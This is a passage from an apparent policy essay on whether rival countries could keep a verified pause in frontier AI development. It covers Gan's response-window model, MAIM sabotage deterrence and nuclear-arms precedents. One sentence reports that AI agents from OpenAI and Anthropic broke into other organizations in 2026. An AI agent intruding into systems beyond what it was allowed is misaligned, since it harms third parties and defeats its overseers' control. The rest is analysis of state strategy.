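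Intelligence could probably also check a promise to shut down a few named sites, since a large data center that has stopped should look cold in thermal images. It couldn't show that the chips were still inside, or that the owner hadn't moved the work elsewhere. Promises to train only small models, stay below a total number of chips or avoid a dangerous method are much harder to check. A spy might expose a violation of any of them, but a government that heard nothing from its spies couldn't conclude that its rival was complying.

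Rivals could make outside checks more useful by copying SALT I's ban on concealment. They might agree not to put data centers underground, jam satellites or cover construction sites. They would need to define concealment, because companies sometimes put cooling equipment indoors for ordinary reasons. SALT I avoided some of this problem by not requiring either side to change its existing construction practices.

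A freeze of this kind could begin before any inspector arrived and last for the year or so governments would need to list and count their chips. During that year, each side would still rely on detecting a hidden project early enough to respond.

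## How does growing compute shorten the time to respond?

How early a government must detect a rival's hidden project depends on how quickly that project could change the balance between them. The response window is the time the government has to detect a secret advance and respond before it becomes decisive. Gan (2026) explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* why this window can shrink during a pause, even if neither rival improves its models and the gap between them stays the same. Companies may keep installing chips, so a country that later breaks the pause will have more compute and advance faster.

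### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower, much like the United States and China. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so if the leader stops, the follower approaches quickly at first and then more slowly as less remains to learn.

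Suppose the follower's own research advances at speed a, the gap is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of it each month. The follower then catches up in

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

δG/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If this ratio is 3.9 and diffusion closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. It would take only six if it kept up its initial speed.

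The six- and twelve-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both estimates are judgments from a set of proposals that the project put together in about a week.

Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly starts again. In the model, compute doubles every six months whether or not there is a pause. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so after a year the follower's own research runs twice as fast as it would have at the start. Diffusion is no faster, because the gap hasn't changed. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It needs 8.61 months if it waits until month 12, and 5.74 months if it waits until month 24.

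An inspection system that is fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breach, they will discover one that begins on the first day in time to respond, but not one that begins a year later.

### What it costs to deter a breakout

The second half of the paper is about whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. They split control equally if both pause or both advance, but if only one advances, it gets all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

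| What a country does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breaks out, and its rival doesn't answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring gives the victim a chance to restart in time, which leaves the cheater with 1.0 instead of 3.2.

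Gan measures monitoring in findings per month, the rate at which it would uncover a breach in progress. If the rate is m and the response window is w months, a breach stays hidden for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But a mutual pause raises each country's payoff by only 1.5, and monitoring that produces one finding per month would lower it by 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings per month. That is an average of one every 18 months. At this rate the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

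| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Within the limit of 0.0556? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter each other, but neither would pay what it costs. The deal could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but there would be no deal if it cost twice as much. The deal would also end sooner if the leader were slow to respond. It could last only until month 14.8 if the leader needed one month to restart its program, and until month 10.9 if it needed two.

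Scher and Thiergart thought it would take two to three years to attach monitoring devices to existing chips. Rivals who start developing those devices only after they pause may therefore run out of time before cheaper monitoring is ready.

Even with deterrence in this example, a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time, because the monitoring needs only a 32 percent chance of catching a breach in time to make cheating no better than complying. A government that wanted to hold the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would need 0.19 findings per month on the first day, more than three times what either side would pay for.

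### How much the date depends on the inputs

Gan admits that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and says the last date is not an estimate of how long a treaty would survive. Small changes to these values change that date a lot. If control is worth 6 instead of 4, the critical window lengthens to 8.6 months and the deal ends around month 12. If control is worth 3, the deal lasts almost until month 30.

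The cost of monitoring includes money and staff but not the security risk of what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that this risk is often what prevents an agreement. The example leaves little room to add it, because a deal becomes impossible from the start once monitoring costs about 74 percent more than assumed.

In the model, every finding is also true and public. In practice, inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, and intelligence agencies would sometimes have evidence they couldn't make public. A leader that restarted over a false alarm would end a pause that its rival was keeping.

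The main example calculates the window for a breakout by the follower but assumes a 12-month window for a breakout by the leader. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the leader's growing compute shortens that window too, and the last date falls to month 12.4.

A more basic problem is that overtaking the frozen leader may not be decisive. In the model, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, in month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack its rival's networks. If the goal is to finish first, the follower gains little by cheating, and the time to respond matters much less.

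Racing remains an equilibrium even when a deal is possible, so the rivals may still not pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that can't reliably see each other stop face a similar problem. They are in a war of attrition, where each holds out for the other to stop first.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of the output. The central argument is that if compute grows and the gap doesn't, a later breakout is faster and monitoring has to detect it sooner. This argument doesn't depend on the simulation code, and it deserves much more confidence than the dates.

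### A race too dangerous to restart

The deal depends on each country's threat to start racing again if it discovers a breach. In the example, a country would do so because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But the chance of catastrophe in the example's race is only 40 percent, compared with 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff in the AI Futures Project's scenario. In Gan's simulation, that risk rises to 80 percent when both countries race.

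At that level, the leader's threat to restart is not credible. Restarting would recover half of strategic control, which is worth 2, but the leader would have only a 20 percent chance of surviving to benefit. The expected gain is therefore 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 that developing AI costs, so the leader would rather lose the race than restart. Because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring will deter it.

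Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the time to respond is too short and the agreement fails again. The agreement therefore works for only about four months, and the rivals need some other reason to hold back for the first six.

If the risk of a full-speed takeoff is 25 percent, the threat is credible immediately, but there is less to gain from a pause, and the deal lasts only until month 0.1 at the baseline monitoring cost. At half that cost, it still ends at month 5.3.

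A vivid danger therefore may not bring rivals together. Fear makes a pause more valuable, but it can also make each side doubt that the other would respond to cheating. This is partly because governments in the model can respond only by restarting the dangerous program. Sanctions could be credible at any level of danger if they hurt enough and took effect before the breakout succeeded.

### Takeoff speed and compute growth

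The last date depends much more on how fast compute grows than on how long takeoff lasts. When Gan doubles takeoff from 18 months to 36, the last date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the last date falls to month 10.9.

The first result follows partly from the model's setup. In both versions, Gan adjusts the model so that the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan also keeps the payoffs the same, although a six-month lead would probably be worth more in a fast takeoff. So the result shows only that a fast takeoff doesn't change how quickly accumulating chips shorten the window, not that a fast takeoff is harmless to an agreement.

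A six-month doubling time matches the growth of one leading company. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may slow further because larger projects take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. A pause might also discourage companies from buying chips, but in the model they buy at the same rate regardless.

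Six months is probably on the fast side for a whole country, so rivals may have somewhat more time to respond than in the example. But if AI is arriving soon because companies are spending heavily on chips, a short timeline makes fast compute growth more likely. The construction boom that makes rivals visible to each other would then also shorten the time they have to respond.

Extra chips may not help a cheater as quickly as they do in Gan's model, however, where the follower's research speeds up as soon as it has more compute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that resumes larger training runs after a pause would only return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been without the pause. If engineers needed many months to learn to use a much larger cluster, the time to respond would shrink more slowly.

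### Stopping the growth of compute

The response window shrinks only because compute grows, so halting that growth would keep the window from shrinking. If compute stays constant, a follower that cheats at month 24 has the same resources as one that cheats on the first day, and needs just as long to catch up. With the model's other inputs unchanged, the response window would be about 15 months throughout the pause. It would start above 12 months because the follower's compute wouldn't grow during the breakout either.

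A halt would cost companies the money they expect to earn from new chips. If the halt raised the cost of pausing in Gan's example from 0.2 to 0.6, the critical window would rise to 17 months and the deal would fail anyway. The two governments would have to weigh the lost revenue against the chance of a lasting pause.

Governments would also have to stop the growth of hidden compute. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dark compute" and recommends acting now to prevent much of it from accumulating. Governments would have to track new chips from the factory or halt their production, because a freeze on construction would not be enough.

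Better methods could keep shortening the time to respond even if nobody added chips. The model treats methods as part of capability, which stops advancing when both countries comply, but researchers might go on finding and publishing improvements that a cheater could use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats progress in methods as a result of investment in compute, which suggests that freezing compute would slow methods too. But the paper's model excludes the possibility of software improving itself explosively without more compute, the case in which a freeze on chips would help least.

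Governments could also lower the permitted level of capability as the time to respond shrinks. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes setting that level by how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The model is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The post recommends two to three years, because AI progress is hard to predict and an estimated three years might turn out to be one. If somebody leaked a better method, the authorities could lower the limit on chip holdings or destroy the most capable permitted models.

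This would adapt to growing compute better than a fixed ceiling, but it might require companies to give up models they already sell. The post's author thinks AI could be only one or two years from fully improving itself, so would destroy at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. The United States and China would also have to agree on how long a breakout would take, and each would prefer the estimate that let it keep more.

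### When the rivals are nearly equal

Zaidi and Dafoe suggested that a more even balance between the United States and the Soviet Union might have helped the Baruch Plan. In Gan's model, however, an agreement is harder to keep when the rivals are more evenly matched, because a leader must be well ahead to have time to respond while the follower catches up.

Suppose the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and advances entirely through its own research. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That is more than either side will pay for, so there is never a deal. Halting compute growth wouldn't make a deal possible, because the follower would still catch up in about five months. Halving the monitoring cost would make one possible, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months, shorter than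 the 4.4 months the follower needs to catch up.

When two countries have equal capability, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, so how long a deal can last depends on how large a lead is decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no deal is possible. If it takes 12 months of progress, the deal can last until month 12.4, or until about month 15 if compute triples each year instead of quadrupling. If the cheater has to complete the whole 18-month takeoff, the deal can last until month 22.8.

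The main example may understate how much China could do by itself. It assumes that the follower's own research moves as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. But national shares from Pilz and colleagues imply that in March 2025 China hosted about 20 percent as much AI supercomputer performance as the United States. The gap between single sites is wider. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In Gan's variants, a deal remains possible until month 8 if the follower's own research matches about 7 percent of the leader's compute, and until month 2.5 if it matches about 18 percent. Neither real-world figure measures how much compute goes into frontier research, and Chinese chips may be harder to use. Still, both suggest that a deal would stop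 being possible much earlier than month 18.9.

Equal prospects in a race make restraint easier. The example assumes that each country would get half of the control if they race. If the leader instead expects 55 percent, the follower gains less from keeping the peace and is more tempted to cheat, so the last date falls to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to month 2.9. Restraint is therefore easiest when the follower is well behind but would still do well in an open race, which is an unusual combination.

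Hostility also affects whether a wide gap is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that Stafford's research also showed that a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

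This gives some support to the view that short timelines make restraint easier. Forethought expects the American lead to fade by 2045. If that is right, rivals who pause soon will have longer to respond to cheating than rivals who pause after China has caught up.

### Learning that the race is close

Monitoring detects cheating and also shows each side how capable the other is. Emery-Xu and colleagues study whether this knowledge makes a race safer. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each state trades safety for speed, but here luck also matters, so the faster state doesn't always win. How much luck matters depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. A state with a half-point lead wins 73 percent of the time if decisiveness is 2 and more than 99 percent of the time if it is 10.

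More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps, since learning each other's capabilities makes rivals race less hard if they are far apart in capability but harder if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with two very hostile states, in which openness makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

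The paper illustrates both effects with history. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union only four. Accurate information might have prevented much of that buildup. Information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed Washington that the Soviet space program was slightly ahead of its own. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite program as urgent, began to hurry it. These cases show how the model could apply but don't test it, since other causes could explain each of them.

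The development of the atomic bomb suggests how decisiveness changes during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it began to spend enormous sums. If AI follows the same path, exchanging information about capabilities will be safer early in the race than in the last months, when each side can see what it has to do to win.

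The model doesn't include agreements between states, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could play a different role where states can make them. While a pause holds, knowing that its rival is close helps each side see how little time it has to respond. But if the pause collapses, both governments will know exactly how close the race is, and they will have more compute than when they stopped.

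## Can a standoff last until an agreement forms?

A pause can become unenforceable before inspectors have the equipment they need. Some people think rivals could hold each other back until then with threats alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

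Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no superpower would let a rival get far ahead in AI. A rival that built a superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it, and everyone might die if it didn't. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expects this has little reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already applies to the United States and China. They dismiss a voluntary halt because, without verification or the threat of force, each side would expect the other to continue in secret.

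MAIM suits a short timeline in some ways. Governments already have spies and hackers, so they don't need to sign a treaty or invent new equipment first. Saboteurs also have large, conspicuous targets as long as frontier training needs huge data centers. As better methods lower the compute needed, saboteurs will have to find smaller data centers, and more of them.

### From spying to missiles

The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI carrying out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

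A state that saw this coming would start with spying. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by stealing the model's weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. It would next turn to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and then to missiles. The most extreme step would be to attack many data centers at once or threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

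They propose several ways to keep such a standoff from becoming a war. Rivals should discuss the escalation ladder beforehand, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They should build up their cyberweapons, which would give them alternatives to missiles, and put data centers far from cities. They should also leave their data centers exposed to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defenses against missiles. Burying a large data center would be hard anyway, since a buried one could take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

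Leaving AI projects exposed to rivals conflicts with AI companies' security work. OpenAI and Anthropic spent part of 2026 improving their security after their agents broke into other organizations. Some of that work will presumably keep foreign hackers out too, making it harder for Beijing to see what the companies are doing or to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists, but consider it implausible to protect them from a superpower.

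The paper presents the standoff as unlikely to last for decades. A state that wants better AI would have a reason to accept inspections, because a rival that could see what a data center was doing would be less likely to attack it. Eventually, as AI made countries richer and relations between them improved, they could develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision. The paper describes this outcome in only a few sentences, and most of the debate since has been about whether the standoff could last that long.

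### Acting on poor evidence

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that either government could see enough to know when to act. Chips and data centers are visible, but progress also depends on algorithms and data, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that it had trained cheaply. Washington might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that a bid for superintelligence had begun.

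A government may attack even if it thinks the alarm is probably false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm from retaliation is 20 if the government attacks, and that the harm from waiting is 100 if the rival really is about to dominate the world and zero if it isn't. Attacking is then the better choice whenever the chance that the alarm is true exceeds 20 percent. Better evidence could prevent a needless attack, but only if it arrived before the government had to decide. Arnold adds that each side can follow the other's reasoning. A government that expects its rival to panic may strike first.

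*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the standoff would last. A government that misreads a stockpile of chips can quickly end it.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, would rather reduce the harm from falling behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to get through a period in which a rival has AGI first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In the example above, if resilience cut the harm from falling behind from 100 to 40, a government would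 attack only if it thought the alarm was at least 50 percent likely to be true. Resilience alone would make a standoff calmer, but it wouldn't slow AI development or give either side a reason to hold back, and Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American progress.

### Lines that nobody can see

A nuclear attack is a single event that everybody recognizes, but companies automate AI research gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a salami-slicing problem, because a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The steps are also hard to measure. In its report on Anthropic, even METR could estimate the company's speedup only within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence agency's estimate would probably be even less precise.

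Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats don't need exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested that limit by taking down the American power grid. Rivals can also clarify their limits over time, and one could use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other had gone too far.

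The power grid is an easier case, though, because everyone would notice if it went down. If a company lets AI do 60 percent of its research this month and 65 percent next month, no moment stands out. One rival might use small acts of sabotage to communicate a limit, but the other needs time to understand the message and change course.

Sources disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, warns that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that MAIM needs a takeoff of intermediate speed. If takeoff is too fast, China won't notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead for China to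 risk a war over its lead.

Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections would let rivals agree on earlier limits with wider safety margins. Abecassis thinks this plan is circular. Governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't threaten a project precisely until inspections let them see it. They could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but the other side would have good reason to resist this as blackmail.

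His alternative is to draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of chips in large data centers. Satellites can see large construction sites, so this would solve much of the observation problem. But few governments would now accept a construction site as grounds for an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that people regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials grasp the danger, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But that doctrine developed over many years, after people had seen what the bomb could do.

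### Would sabotage stop a determined rival?

A sabotaged developer may start again. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved copy. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the exercises he has seen, where players act out a crisis between the United States and China, covert sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but stopped neither.

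Delay may be enough if the aim is to gain time for an agreement, but the delay would have to be long. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI development by at least six months. If an agreement and its inspection equipment took two years to prepare, China would need to cause four six-month delays, against companies that had learned from each attack.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue the program. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a program. The state would have to divert money from research to defenses, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking another attack. If it hardened its data centers and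 refused to talk, others would at least know what it intended.

The attacker may also be deterred. In 2018 the US government said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack, including a cyberattack, with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They also suggest that the United States could reject MAIM altogether by promising massive retaliation and hiding its progress, though they call this risky.

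Delaney later estimated probabilities for the case in which China threatens an American project. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then carry out sabotage that causes at least six months' delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are one person's judgments, and he acknowledges that China's willingness to attack depends partly on whether it expects Washington to back down. Even if such a standoff forms, he thinks it will last for years only if each side can verify that the other isn't secretly breaking out.

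### A milder threat

Rivals can also hold each other back by threatening to resume racing, as in Gan's model of a pause. This threat is much less provocative than sabotage, because a country that restarts its own program attacks nobody. Gan doesn't model sabotage, but the payoffs in the main example allow a rough comparison of the two threats. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race.

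Suppose sabotage stops a cheater early enough that the risk of catastrophe and the balance of power are the same as if it had never cheated. The cheater still loses 0.8 by developing AI, instead of the 0.2 it would have lost by pausing, so it ends up with 1.9. That is worse than complying but much better than a race. The table shows how likely the response must be to make cheating no better than complying.

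| Response to cheating | Cheater's payoff | Chance of response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resume the race | 1.0 | 0.7/2.2 = 32% |
| Stop the project by sabotage | 1.9 | 0.7/1.3 = 54% |
| Sabotage plus further punishment | 0 | 0.7/3.2 = 22% |

Sabotage therefore deters less than a resumed race unless it comes with further punishment. If attacks worked only half the time, and failed attacks did the cheater no harm, even certain detection wouldn't be enough. Further punishment would deter more, but Abecassis warns that it carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

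On the other hand, when a race would be extremely dangerous, a threat to sabotage a cheater's program may be easier to believe than a threat to restart one's own, because sabotage doesn't require resuming a race that might kill everyone. In Gan's example, a country that restarts its program gets a payoff of 1.0. If it stops the cheater instead, it gets 2.5 minus its losses from the attack, so it would rather attack as long as those losses are below 1.5. But the attack might start a war, and the losses could then be far greater than 1.5.

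A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested stealing a rival's model as a middle option. Theft is arguably a form of sabotage too, since it narrows the gap that makes the rival dangerous. It is less likely than a missile strike to start a war, but it gives another government a dangerous model and doesn't slow AI development.

### Stopping nuclear tests without inspectors

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 relied on the milder threat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, as they began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. No inspectors checked that they had stopped. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, and President Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its promise. He still did not resume testing, and none of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

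The pause in testing was fairly easy to begin. All three countries had just finished large series of tests and had results to study. Instruments could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from far away, and each country could resume testing if another did.

During the moratorium on nuclear testing, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out 35 experiments from January 1960, each with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. The Eisenhower administration decided that they didn't count as tests. An uninspected halt on "dangerous" AI research would similarly let governments and companies decide for themselves which research counted as dangerous.

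The promises also weakened over time. Eisenhower had committed the United States for only one year at a time. At the end of 1959 he declared it free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In Geneva, the Americans wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three.

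On August 30, 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and dozens more by early November, including the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but didn't begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. Soviet scientists had prepared for their tests during the moratorium, which didn't forbid preparation. In March 1962 President Kennedy cited secret preparations among his reasons "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

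The moratorium thus lasted longer than it might take to build monitoring equipment for AI. But the governments didn't settle how to verify a ban in that time, so their 1963 treaty had to leave out underground tests. The United States could safely respond slowly because a few months of extra testing didn't let the Soviet Union win the Cold War. Preparations to break a halt would be harder to tolerate with AI, because a government could collect chips and work out better methods during a halt in training, then break it with much of the work done.

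### Eight days in 1991

Rivals have also disarmed quickly without inspection. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. He also said it would take tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. Neither insisted on a treaty or inspectors, and over the following years both countries withdrew thousands of warheads.

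A shared danger helped. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with nuclear weapons scattered across several of its republics. Bush wanted Moscow to gather the smaller weapons before someone else got them, and he could make that easier by acting first. This supports the idea that fear can produce restraint within days, even when negotiating it would have taken years.

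The sacrifice was small, however. American commanders had little use for nuclear artillery in Europe once Germany had reunited and Soviet troops were leaving. If Moscow cheated, the United States would still have thousands of long-range weapons to deter it. American officials later said that Russia hadn't kept all its promises, but the United States didn't bring back what it had given up. Frontier AI is closer to the long-range missiles than to the artillery shells, because each side considers it the capability it most needs to keep.

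Two months earlier, Bush and Gorbachev had also signed START, which required detailed inspections of long-range weapons. They could trust each other's promises about smaller weapons partly because they had agreed to check the larger ones. Rivals in AI could likewise make quick, unverified promises about things that wouldn't decide the race, such as which military systems AI may control. Those promises might improve relations, but they wouldn't stop anyone from training a larger model.

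### After New START

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would respect the limits, and the two governments soon stopped exchanging data.

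For the next three years, each side had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying. The US government judged that Russia had not exceeded the warhead limit by a large amount, but may have exceeded it slightly for parts of 2024. The US didn't need to be certain about a small excess, although it could no longer be.

The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump had said this sounded like a good idea, but he let the treaty lapse without a formal agreement and called for a new treaty. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did. That left a conditional promise, much like the test moratorium after 1959.

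Such a promise can survive for a while because nuclear arsenals change slowly and a few hundred extra warheads wouldn't let either side disarm the other. Each side can see a large buildup coming and respond to it. An AI standoff would be similarly robust only if a small breach made little difference, which is roughly what people who expect a fast takeoff deny.

### Time needed and time available

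A standoff only has to last until rivals have negotiated an agreement and built the means to verify it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the verification equipment would take one to two years. In the main example in Gan's paper, the two countries can sustain a pause until month 18.9. The table subtracts the time for the equipment from the time available.

| Version of Gan's example | Pause can last until month | Left over if equipment takes 1 year | Left over if equipment takes 2 years |
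|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 | 6.9 months | None (5.1 months short) |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 | 19.8 months | 7.8 months |
| Follower's own research matches 7% of leader's compute | 8 | None (4 months short) | None (16 months short) |

If engineers wait for a signed agreement before they start, the negotiation has to fit in the time left over. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, which is longer than any version allows. New START took about a year, but it built on two decades of earlier inspections. If engineers work while diplomats talk, the standoff only has to outlast whichever takes longer. The main example then leaves almost 19 months for the talks if the equipment takes one year, but a two-year project still finishes too late.

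This comparison is only illustrative. Gan's date comes from invented payoffs, and the estimate for the equipment doesn't include installing it on millions of chips. More importantly, the countries in the example have already agreed to pause and to pay for monitoring, so they are not in an uninspected standoff. If they had only spies and satellites, the pause might fail sooner. At the start, monitoring needs to produce only one finding every 31 months on average, but the Soviet biological weapons program stayed largely hidden for much longer than that.

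The comparison may also be too pessimistic. Governments could pay for the equipment before anyone pauses, so part of the two years would pass before the response window begins to shrink. They could also keep the window from shrinking if they stopped adding chips.

A standoff that collapses may still have helped if researchers used the time to make AI safer. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed, 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause and 7 percent after a 24-month one. But these figures apply only if the danger ends as soon as one country completes its takeoff, for example because it can then protect everyone. If the other country completes its own too, the risk is 79 percent even after a 24-month pause.

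The race would also restart with more compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a developer that learns nothing about safety while it waits. Pausing means it spends longer with a dangerous model, but the added compute then takes it through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In the paper's example, a pause lowers the total risk if it starts before month 12.8 of the takeoff and raises it if it starts later. This assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If haste causes enough mistakes to more than double the monthly danger, the faster restart could add risk even after an early pause.

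### When a standoff becomes comfortable

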